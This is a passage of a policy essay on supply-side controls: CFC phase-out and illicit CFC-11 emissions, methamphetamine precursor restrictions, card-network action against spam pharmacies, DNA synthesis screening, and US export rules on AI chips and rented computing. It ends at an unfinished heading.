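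In 1990 Congress began recovering part of the gain through an excise tax on CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals. The tax per pound was higher for chemicals that did more damage. Producers kept their free allowances, but the allowances were worth less because holders also had to pay the tax. Because the tax and the tightening cap operated together, the fall in output does not show what either would have achieved alone.

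The cap would have been much more painful without substitutes. Chemical companies were still developing many of them when the treaty was signed, and the largest CFC producers later gained the most from selling them. A company with a replacement to sell has less reason to defend the old product or stall. Falkner (2005) describes the 1987 agreement as only a partial solution and argues that business helped turn it into an effective one. In his account, the industries that used CFCs became more important as countries implemented and tightened the treaty between 1988 and 1995. These firms had to redesign refrigerators, foams and air conditioners.

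Some substitutes also damaged the ozone layer. HCFCs do less damage than CFCs, but governments later had to phase them out too, with a US deadline of 2030. GAO had urged the EPA to use its full legal powers to assess the safety and environmental effects of substitutes while companies were still developing them.

By 1996 the United States and the European Union had ended CFC production and imports, apart from minor exemptions, with limited economic disruption, according to Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. *An International Climate Success Story*, by the Climate Leadership Council, a group that promotes market-based climate policy, credits the treaty and national policies with reducing ozone-depleting substances by 98% from 1990 levels. Emissions fell more slowly than production because old foam and equipment leak for decades.

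Countries had different deadlines for ending CFC production, which created an opportunity for smugglers. Developing countries could keep making CFCs until 2010. In the United States, owners of older cars and cooling equipment still needed CFCs for repairs after 1996, but they could legally buy only stockpiled or recycled material. Smugglers bought new CFCs abroad, where they were cheap, and some labeled them as recycled to get them through customs. They profited from the higher price that scarcity created in the United States and avoided the excise tax.

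### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

Since 2006, countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical used mainly in insulating foam. But in 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues concluded from air samples that somebody was probably still making it (*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*).

The researchers assumed that CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years in the atmosphere on average, so its concentration would fall by about 1.7% a year if nobody released any more. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by 0.85% a year, because old foam was still leaking the gas. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by only about 0.4% a year. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, they estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000, or about 25%.

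Two other measurements suggested new emissions. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by half, as it would if emissions in the north had risen. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air that was high in CFC-11 also became high in other industrial gases, including some that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. This pattern had not appeared before 2012.

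Montzka and colleagues considered whether the gas could have come from old buildings. Demolition releases the gas from foam, but those emissions should grow slowly and appear first in rich countries, and US emissions had fallen between 2008 and 2014. Without new production, old stocks would have had to leak twice as fast as they had fifteen years earlier to explain the readings.

Changes in air circulation were a more serious possibility, and the researchers thought they might account for as much as half of the apparent increase. A later analysis that corrected for circulation again put the increase at 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 7,000, between 2008–2012 and 2014–2018.

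Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern mainland China. Such air measurements can show which region emissions come from but not which industry, so the evidence about foam comes from other sources. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11 after the ban, and the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants. EFCTC, a European industry body for fluorocarbons, noted a press suggestion that relatively small foam operations were responsible but thought the facts still needed to be established.

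EFCTC also argued that the extra emissions added only about 1% to the chlorine in the upper atmosphere and would not significantly affect the recovery of the ozone layer if they stayed at that level. Montzka and colleagues found that the emissions had slowed the decline of chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22%. Both figures can be right, because a small addition to a large stock can still offset a substantial part of a slow decline.

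Factories were making more CFC-11 than was escaping into the air, because most of it stays in the foam for years. Later estimates put unreported production at an average of 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. Developing countries' reported production had peaked in the late 1990s at less than 50,000 tonnes a year. Small users can therefore add up to a large illegal market, but that market still depends on plants to supply it. Chinese inspections in 2018 and 2019 found only a small fraction of the production that the air samples implied.

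Emissions nevertheless dropped after China announced tougher enforcement. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 tonnes below their 2014 to 2017 average. The region accounts for roughly 60% of the global decline, plus or minus 30 percentage points, so producers elsewhere may also have stopped, though nobody has identified any. Foam made in the meantime will keep leaking for many years.

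Global CFC-11 emissions peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, so the extra 13,000 tonnes a year reversed only about 4% of the reduction since then. But scientists took about five years to report the increase, which did not appear in governments' own production figures.

### The 1995 action against drug suppliers

In the 1990s, producers of methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant, depended on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. Making these precursors takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so legal production was concentrated even though the drug came from many small laboratories. Congress began regulating bulk powder in 1988 but left tablets unregulated, and drug producers switched to tablets. A 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets and gave the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) more power to oversee suppliers.

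The U.S. Department of Justice reported that between May and December 1995, the DEA seized more than 25 metric tons of precursors from three companies it considered "rogue" suppliers. According to records seized in one search, a single manufacturer had bought about 191 metric tons of bulk precursor. That is more than seven times what the agency seized from all three companies, so the loss of the suppliers probably mattered more than the loss of their stock.

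Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used this sudden loss of supply to study what happens when a drug becomes scarce. They compared the drug's price and purity, and records of hospital admissions, treatment and arrests, before and after the middle of 1995:

| Measure | Change after the supply cut | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | tripled | back to its original level within 4 months |
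| Purity | fell from 90% to 20% | close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | fell 50% | close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | fell 35% | close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | fell 50% | close to their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%. There was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, which is disappointing if restricting the drug was partly meant to protect people from its users.

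Purity took much longer to recover than price. For part of that time, buyers may have been paying the old price for a weaker drug, so price alone would understate how long the shortage lasted. The slower recovery in hospital admissions fits this explanation, although some people who stopped using during the shortage may have taken a while to start again.

The changes were so large and abrupt that they are hard to attribute to an existing trend. The recovery is weaker evidence because the study mainly compares one period with another. If the drug market or government policy changed for another reason during those eighteen months, the comparison cannot separate the effect of that change from the fading of the supply cut. Nicosia and Dobkin made this point themselves in later work with Matthew Weinberg.

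Dobkin and Nicosia, whose conclusion Shostack reproduces in *It's hard to change a market*, called the action possibly the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. They credited the success to the fact that a few suppliers dominated the input market, and doubted that it would be easy to repeat for cocaine or heroin, whose sources are more dispersed.

### What later limits on shops did

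After 1995, drug producers switched to whatever the rules still allowed. A 1996 law tightened controls on larger sales but exempted tablets in blister packs. A 2000 law lowered the threshold for other sales but kept the exemption. Domestic laboratories came to rely on cold medicines from ordinary shops. This moved the point of control from a few chemical companies to every pharmacy and grocery that sold the tablets.

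Thirty-five states restricted these sales between 2004 and 2006, before or alongside a federal law. They limited how much a customer could buy and required shops to keep the medicines behind a counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required customers to show identification, and 24 states made shops keep a logbook of buyers.

In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) used the laws' different starting dates to compare states month by month, much as Kopczuk and colleagues had done with diesel taxes. The comparison mattered because police were already finding fewer laboratories nationwide before most of the laws began.

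The laws reduced the number of discovered laboratories by an estimated 36%, or about five a month in a typical state that had previously found fourteen a month. This estimate could be too low, because some police departments visited people whose names appeared repeatedly in the logbooks and may therefore have found a larger share of the remaining laboratories.

The number of the smallest laboratories fell by about 32%, and the number of slightly larger ones by 54%. The number in the largest group fell by 22%, but that estimate was not precise enough to rule out chance. The researchers estimated that total production capacity within a state, across laboratories of every size, fell by 26%, or by 17% if the number of the largest laboratories did not really fall.

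Users seem to have noticed very little. The price had averaged $49 a gram, and estimates of the price change ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, none distinguishable from zero. Purity did not fall and may have risen slightly. The researchers found no change in positive drug tests at workplaces or hospitals, or in arrests for the group of drugs that includes methamphetamine.

The drug tests are better at showing whether people use methamphetamine than how much they use. A urine test can detect the drug for three to five days. Halving the dose shortens that period by only 9 to 12 hours, so users could have cut back considerably without many more of them passing the test. The workplace data also ended in April 2006, too early to follow the last states for a full year. Still, a shortage should have raised the price, which did not change.

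Imports are the likely explanation. The DEA estimated that domestic laboratories with a capacity under 10 pounds supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine that Americans consumed in 2004. If a quarter of that production disappeared, national supply would fall by about 9% before anyone replaced it. Smugglers from Mexico could make up the difference, and the DEA reported that imports from Mexico rose around the time the laws took effect.

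Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker reached a similar conclusion about a stricter rule that made the medicines available only by prescription. Such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories, but the researchers found no evidence that they affected the drug's price. They also did not expect its use to change much, since production could move to another state.

The retail limits had almost no measurable effect on drug use, but closing laboratories still had value because they can catch fire and they leave toxic waste. Dobkin and colleagues counted the reduction in laboratories as a success in itself, and weighed it against the burden on manufacturers, shops and people who only wanted cold medicine.

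### Why the results lasted longer for CFCs

Governments wanted refrigerator makers to replace CFCs with something else, so substitution helped the CFC controls work. It weakened the drug controls, because a producer that found another precursor, or another source of the same one, was still making the drug. The Office of Justice Programs' *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control 1990s* records that traffickers began using substitute precursors and diverting shipments from domestic and foreign distributors. Midgette and Reuter (2024) still list the wide choice of substitute precursors among the reasons synthetic drugs are harder to control than drugs from plants.

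New suppliers also found it easier to enter the drug market than the CFC market. A firm needed allowances to make CFCs legally, and existing producers had a reason to report rivals who had none. The drug market had no such allowances, and after the 1995 seizures the higher drug price rewarded anyone who could obtain precursors by other means. Controls can also change who the suppliers are. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* describes how organized crime and foreign nationals became more involved in the Czech trade, which small producers had dominated, after limits on precursors. It reports no corresponding fall in arrests or nonfatal poisonings.

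Evading the rules was probably more profitable for a drug producer than for a foam maker. A foam maker using banned CFC-11 saved only the difference in price from a legal alternative, and it sold its foam in an ordinary market where inspectors could test it. A drug producer could pay much more for its main ingredient and stay in business. If a precursor made up 5% of the drug's selling price and the producer passed on the full increase, a tenfold rise in the precursor's cost would add 45% to that price. Drug producers were also already breaking the law, so a rule against buying the precursor added little to their risk. But the CFC-11 episode shows that even modest savings can support a large illegal trade if nobody inspects the factories.

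The Montreal Protocol eventually imposed the same ban on CFC production everywhere, and members could put pressure on countries that stayed outside. The European Union, for example, banned imports of ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them from countries outside the agreement. Control of drug precursors depended more on cooperation between individual governments. In the 1990s the United States obtained close cooperation from Switzerland, the Czech Republic and India, but only limited help elsewhere.

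Mexico later restricted its own imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Mexican methamphetamine production fell in 2007 and early 2008, and the drug became harder to find in many American cities. Traffickers were already getting precursors from Southeast Asia, and they began getting more from South America. After the first half of 2008, supply in the United States stabilized and possibly grew, probably in part because American laboratories had increased production again. By 2025, methamphetamine in the United States was more than 90% pure, according to testimony before the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025). It had been about that pure before the 1995 seizures.

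## Requiring suppliers to screen their customers

Requiring suppliers to screen their customers barely changes the price for most customers, so it suits an input with many lawful users and a few dangerous ones. The supplier must be able to tell the two groups apart, and must refuse to sell to the dangerous users or report them to the authorities.

### When a screening duty works

Kraakman called the penalties behind such duties gatekeeper liability. They usually supplement the law against the wrongdoers themselves, so they are most useful where that law does not deter enough people. Whether they work depends on three conditions: the supplier can detect misuse at a reasonable cost, it has a reason to comply, and its customers cannot easily switch to a laxer supplier.

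Penalizing a supplier that cannot detect misuse does little good. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a survey of when the law should hold firms responsible for their employees, reaches this conclusion about employers who cannot monitor their staff. Liability still raises such a firm's costs, so the firm may do less of the risky business, but the business it continues to do is no safer.

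Suppliers usually comply to avoid a penalty. According to *Beware of the Watchdog* (Alzola, 2017), Kraakman thought the law should punish gatekeepers for failure rather than reward them for success, because outsiders can see the misconduct a gatekeeper let through but not the misconduct it prevented. Rewards can work where a gatekeeper's contribution is easy to observe.

Penalties can also discourage a firm from looking for misconduct. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a customer misuses a supplier's product, and a 20% chance that investigators trace any misuse to the supplier. With a penalty of $1 million, the supplier's expected penalty is 0.10 × 0.20 × $1 million, or $20,000. If the supplier then starts monitoring its customers, suppose the chance of misuse falls to 6%, but the supplier's new records raise the chance of tracing it to 50%. The expected penalty rises to $30,000,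 even though monitoring has prevented 40% of the misuse. Kraakman credits the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen with identifying this problem in 1994. One solution is to penalize only firms that failed to take reasonable steps. Another is to stop prosecutors from using evidence from a firm's own checks.

The third condition is the hardest to meet when there are several suppliers. If each of ten suppliers independently catches a risky customer 90% of the time, a customer who tries all ten has a 65% chance of finding one that will sell. Reporting helps because the first supplier to refuse can warn the other nine.

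### The banks behind spam

Researchers have tested these ideas on the payment services that online sellers of counterfeit goods relied on around 2010. Most spammers were advertisers who worked for a commission of 30% to 50%. A business called an affiliate program ran the online shop, took the payment and arranged delivery. It needed internet addresses, computers to host its shops, a source of goods and a bank. In a card payment, the buyer's bank sends money through a network such as Visa to the seller's bank, called the acquiring bank.

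In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the stage of spam-advertised sales that sellers would find hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites and grouped those with similar pages. This led them to 45 affiliate programs selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and software. They then attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorized 76, and the card records showed that only 13 acquiring banks had handled them.

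Three banks served the programs behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. That is a share of advertising, not sales, and a program that sends a lot of spam may sell relatively little. The figure also rests on the assumption that all of a program's sites used the same bank, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions.

Concentration alone would not have made the banks a good target, because one company had also registered almost 40% of the internet addresses. The difference was how quickly a seller could replace what it lost:

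| What the seller needs | Share handled by the largest supplier | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | almost 40% | often under $1 |
| Web hosting | just over 10% | from about $30 a month |
| Account at an acquiring bank | over 60% | several days or weeks of checks, plus fees |

There were thousands of banks, but few would knowingly take this business. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months, and although many programs changed banks in that time, the researchers came across only one bank they hadn't seen before.

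The banks had reason to comply because the card networks could fine them. As Krebs on Security (2012) explains, the networks' contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. When someone complains, the network warns the merchant's bank, which investigates and can contest the complaint. If the bank neither contests it nor stops the sales, the fines increase. A bank that persists can lose the right to handle cards, which would cost it far more than a few pill sellers bring in.

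### What happened when banks closed accounts

The 2011 study could only predict that closing accounts would hurt the sellers. Soon after, owners of drug and software brands began making their own test purchases and complaining to the card networks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) used those complaints to test the prediction in *Priceless*. They followed 40 programs for about two years, completed 429 orders through 30 banks and obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints.

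With few exceptions, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same program. They compared these cases with accounts that fell out of use without a known complaint:

| Next attempt to buy | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, medicines (32 accounts) | Complaint, software (16 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
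| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints forced medicine sellers to change banks, but there is no sign that the complaints made sellers more likely to stop selling. Changing banks was still expensive. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of each merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and a seller that loses its account may never get that money. In many cases, the amount held back could exceed $1 million.

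Software sellers did worse, probably because one large manufacturer went after all of them and complained about each new account they opened. Six failures out of 16 is a small sample, but the sellers' own messages support the finding. One program told its advertisers in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. At least two others kept their banks by dropping that manufacturer's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about copies of it.

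The comparison has weaknesses. Brand owners chose whom to complain about, so the two groups of accounts may have differed from the start. Some purchases might also have failed because the seller suspected the buyer was an investigator, not because it had lost its bank.

Some sellers adapted by keeping accounts at more than one bank, so that losing one would not stop their sales. Others misdescribed their business. The share of medicine sellers' transactions that carried the wrong category rose from about 10% in 2010 to close to 70% by mid-2012. Sellers also began screening their customers to keep investigators out, which drove away real buyers. After one program started asking new customers for photo identification, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders went through. The contest continued for years, and McCoy (2016) described payment firms that shared blacklists to block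 test purchases.

Moving to other forms of payment mostly failed because customers would not follow. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) found the same pattern in the leaked customer records of a service that attacked websites for a fee. The records covered July 2014 to July 2016, a period in which researchers and police disrupted the service's access to PayPal. The service turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch. Online sellers of cheap pills need thousands of customers, who will often give up if they can't pay in the usual way, whereas a methamphetamine producer will go to great lengths to replace a lost ingredient.

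### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often save laboratory work by ordering DNA from companies that build it to a specified sequence. Someone could also order genetic material from a dangerous virus this way. A company that screens compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. It can detect misuse more easily than a bank or a chip maker can, because the order itself can reveal the danger.

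Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* traces it to software that private groups developed in the mid-2000s. The US government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010, and the industry turned it into standards. Many of the largest suppliers now screen their orders and keep records of them, according to GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's main screening group, has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of world capacity, but capacity is a poor guide to where a dangerous customer would place an order.

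US law did not require suppliers to screen as of January 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants it to. The government had instead tried to influence suppliers through their customers, with an April 2024 framework that told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen (summarized in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Laboratories without federal money faced no such condition. The framework also let suppliers vouch for themselves, which left dangerous gaps, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025).

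An executive order of May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. In early September 2026, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page still listed the new version as forthcoming. Members of Congress have introduced several bills. The broadest, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers and would check compliance with audits and test orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. California legislators have proposed a state law. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory across the EU.

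A single supplier that does not screen its customers matters far more in DNA synthesis than in payments. A pill seller needs a bank every day, so losing most of the willing banks threatens the whole business, whereas someone planning an attack with a pathogen may need to buy only once. Even if companies with 95% of the market screened perfectly, screening could stop almost none of the buyers who knew which companies did not do it. Emily Leproust, chief executive of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, has said that the vast majority of companies are "good actors" but that some are not. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in recent tests several US companies were willing to ship fragments of tightly regulated viruses without asking about the customer.

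Companies that screen also pay for it while their rivals do not. This helps explain why leading suppliers have asked for a legal requirement, which would keep them from being undercut. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) adds that a requirement would make screening cheaper through economies of scale. A state law would do less because customers can order from elsewhere, and a national law would still leave the problem of foreign suppliers. The article argues that Chinese companies would adopt American standards to keep their American customers. That seems plausible for companies with many such customers, but it would not affect a supplier that sells nothing in the United States or a dangerous buyer who lives elsewhere.

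### Why small customers bear most of the cost

A tax grows with the amount a customer buys, but a background check costs about the same for a small laboratory as for a large drug company. The supplier earns back the cost only if the customer spends enough:

**Break-even spending = yearly cost of the check ÷ profit margin**

If a check costs $500 a year and the supplier earns 10% on its sales, the break-even point is $500 ÷ 0.10, or $5,000. The supplier loses money on anyone who spends less:

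| Customer's yearly spending | Profit before the check | Profit after the check | Check as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | −$400 | 50% |
| $5,000 | $500 | $0 | 10% |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $4,500 | 1% |
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $99,500 | 0.05% |

The supplier could charge its smallest customers a $400 fee each, but that would raise their costs by 40%, and many would leave. The same calculation would apply to know-your-customer checks on people who buy AI chips or rent time in data centers.

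The risk of a penalty raises the break-even point further. Suppose that one in every thousand customers in some foreign country will misuse the product, and that the supplier will then pay $1 million. The expected penalty is $1,000 per customer, so with the check included, each customer costs the supplier $1,500 a year and has to spend $15,000 to be worth keeping. If the supplier cannot tell which customers will misuse the product, the simplest response is to stop selling to the country, which also cuts off the 999 in every thousand who would have done nothing wrong.

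Many banks similarly refuse entire categories of online merchant, such as pharmacies and pornography sites, according to McCoy and colleagues. Payment firms that accept these merchants may charge them 10% of revenue or more, while an ordinary shop might pay less than 2%. In February 2011 one Latvian bank closed nearly all of its accounts for the kind of pharmacy the researchers were studying. Those pharmacies were largely illegal, so few people would call that a loss, but refusing a whole category also excludes any honest firms in it.

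Auditors are another example, since US law made them more answerable for their clients after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Alzola quotes Daniel Goelzer, a member of the board that oversees American auditors, as saying that some small public companies were "finding it harder to engage or retain" one of the four largest audit firms. This was Goelzer's impression, and he did not say how many companies were affected.

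The best-known case is correspondent banking, in which a large international bank holds accounts for smaller foreign banks so that those banks' customers can send and receive money abroad. When the World Bank surveyed banking authorities in 2015, about half reported that these relationships were declining. Critics blame the cost of checks for money laundering, while some banks say the accounts earned too little. These explanations can both be true, because a fixed cost is most likely to make an account unprofitable when the account earns little. A survey like this therefore cannot show how many relationships would have survived without the checks.

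Customers who lose a supplier this way often have nobody to appeal to. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, regards large firms that police others as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that a badly designed system gives those firms authority without accountability. Alzola makes the more basic objection that it may be unfair to punish an intermediary for what somebody else did. He also argues that gatekeeper duties can have bad effects, including on which clients auditors accept.

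### How to keep small customers

Suppliers can share the cost of checks. If ten suppliers rely on a single $500 check, each pays $50, and the break-even point falls from $5,000 to $500. Sharing also prevents customers who fail the check from trying another of the ten suppliers. In the earlier example, a risky customer had a 65% chance of finding a seller among ten independent suppliers that each caught 90% of such customers. With one shared check of the same quality, the chance is 10%. However, anyone who passes can buy from all ten, and an honest customer who fails by mistake cannot buy from any of them. A shared check therefore needs a way to correct errors quickly.

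A regulator can also exempt small purchases, which protects the customers least able to pay. The exemption adds little risk if harm depends on quantity, as with large-scale money laundering. It works badly if a small amount is dangerous, as with DNA, or if many small purchases add up to a large one, as with cold tablets used to make methamphetamine.

A safe harbor protects a supplier from penalties if it has followed a set procedure, even if a customer later does harm. It would keep the $500 check but remove the expected penalty of $1,000, lowering the break-even point for the foreign customers from $15,000 back to $5,000. It also gives the supplier less reason to fear that its own records will be used against it. A milder version limits the penalty to the supplier's share of the blame. The European Commission has recommended this for auditors.

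The weakness of a safe harbor is that a supplier may follow the procedure and look no further. A supplier that can certify its own compliance may not even follow the procedure. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article on DNA screening in The Scientist, argues that a rule without audits or consequences is in effect voluntary. But audits are also a fixed cost, and here small suppliers bear most of it. In 2011 Visa began requiring $100 million in equity from banks that took on new high-risk online merchants. Such a rule excludes small banks whether or not they are careful, and leaves the remaining merchants with fewer banks to choose from.

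## Export controls on AI chips and rented computing power

The United States first tried to keep AI chips from certain foreign companies by restricting sales, but those companies could still rent time on chips in other countries. In November 2026 the government therefore required chip sellers and foreign data centers to screen renters, a duty much like those of banks and DNA suppliers.

### The chain from machine to renter

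Making an AI chip starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Factories called foundries use these machines to make chips that other companies design. Nvidia, the leading designer, owns no chip factory and relies mainly on TSMC, a foundry company in Taiwan. Server makers build the chips into computers, and data center operators buy the computers to use or rent out.

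| Stage | Main firms |
|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel |
| Fast memory that sits beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, then AMD; Google and Amazon also design their own |
| Data centers that rent out chips | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, plus many smaller operators |
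| Renters | Companies, universities and individuals in most countries |

The data center business is less concentrated than the supply of chips. The three largest cloud companies have much of the business, but anyone with a building, enough electricity and the money can buy chips and rent them out. An operator in Malaysia with a thousand chips can serve a customer in another country as easily as a local one.

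A regulator that moves up the supply chain has fewer firms to supervise, but those firms know less about how people will use the chips. ASML cannot tell which chips a foundry will make with its machines. Nvidia usually knows who first buys a chip, and the data center's operator knows who rents it. The renter may serve customers neither company knows about.

### How US rules moved along the chain

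The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers most export controls, imposed its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced chips and computers as well as chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the aim was to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they needed for the most capable AI models.

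A year later BIS also restricted shipments to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The National Law Review (2026) notes that this wording did not expressly cover a data center that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared able to rent access to them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips.

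In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also added a control on the weights of certain unpublished models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Chip companies and allied governments objected. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, leaving no explicit limit on renting computing power.

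The next change, a January 2026 rule, made it easier to sell chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). It replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review. Sellers must show, among other things, that the exports will not take foundry capacity away from US customers. A seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments of that product for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also check its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

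The 50% condition is a quantity limit that rises and falls with American demand. A company that ships a million chips to US customers may ship up to 500,000 of the same product to China, which would be a third of the combined total. If US sales double, the limit doubles, even if the risk from Chinese use has not changed.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and restricts large-scale renting of computing power by companies from certain countries. This is the current rule, and it took effect on November 19, 2026, with public comments open until January 19, 2027. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order changed the official term.

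A company is a restricted customer if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore a restricted customer.

A seller needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that gives restricted customers access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, measures a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. The requirement applies to data centers in any foreign country, including close allies. BIS will consider applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply.

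Capacity in separate buildings is added together if the buildings are "linked data centers", and a digital link is enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. Without this provision, a cloud company could stay below the threshold by giving the same customer 500 chips in each of ten connected buildings.

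Suppose a server maker wants to sell to a data center in Japan. It must first obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data center's customers. The server maker must also be able to give this information to BIS. If the data center cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use, and the server maker must resolve the doubt before it ships anything.

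This presumption gives sellers less reason to avoid looking for misconduct, because a seller that gets no answer is in a worse legal position than one that investigates and finds nothing wrong. But the seller still depends on what the data center tells it, and complete but false records may look better than an honest admission of uncertainty.

The rule also covers some indirect use. A data center operator might rent chips to an unrestricted company that trains a model for a Chinese company or gives it access to a model. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS counts both arrangements as access "for" the Chinese company. Operators may therefore need to ask their customers about those customers' own clients, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some operators will have to renegotiate contracts to get the answers.

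A data center can also come under the rule long after it buys the chips. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a license even if the chips stay in the same rack. The duty applies to whoever holds the chips, even if that company had no part in importing them. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), sellers that ship without a license must warn recipients about this requirement.

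Data centers that already provided a "significant" volume of compute to restricted customers must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by February 17, 2027 to continue. The rule does not define "significant", but WilmerHale infers in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS means the 12,000,000 threshold. A data center that continues without a license faces "future export restrictions", and losing access to new chips could cost it more than losing its Chinese customers. The card networks had similar power over banks that served pill sellers.

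### Five countries and the foundries

The rule adds a separate license requirement for shipping chips, in any quantity and for any use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to prohibited users. Holland & Knight also list a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but the rule's summary names only the other five countries.

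Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent can receive chips in the five countries without this license if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. This probably moves business toward a few large firms that US officials can supervise. The limit on renting to restricted customers still applies to those firms.

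The Commerce Department also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions and tighter licensing for the whole country. Without these penalties, a government that gains jobs and investment from data centers may have little reason to ask who rents them.

A Chinese company could also avoid buying or renting American chips by designing its own and having a foreign foundry make them. To prevent this, BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the foundry can show otherwise. The November rule gives foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer is based. The control applies at the most concentrated part of the supply chain, but it also affects harmless designers. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli companies that do not already have approved status.

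### How much computing the threshold allows

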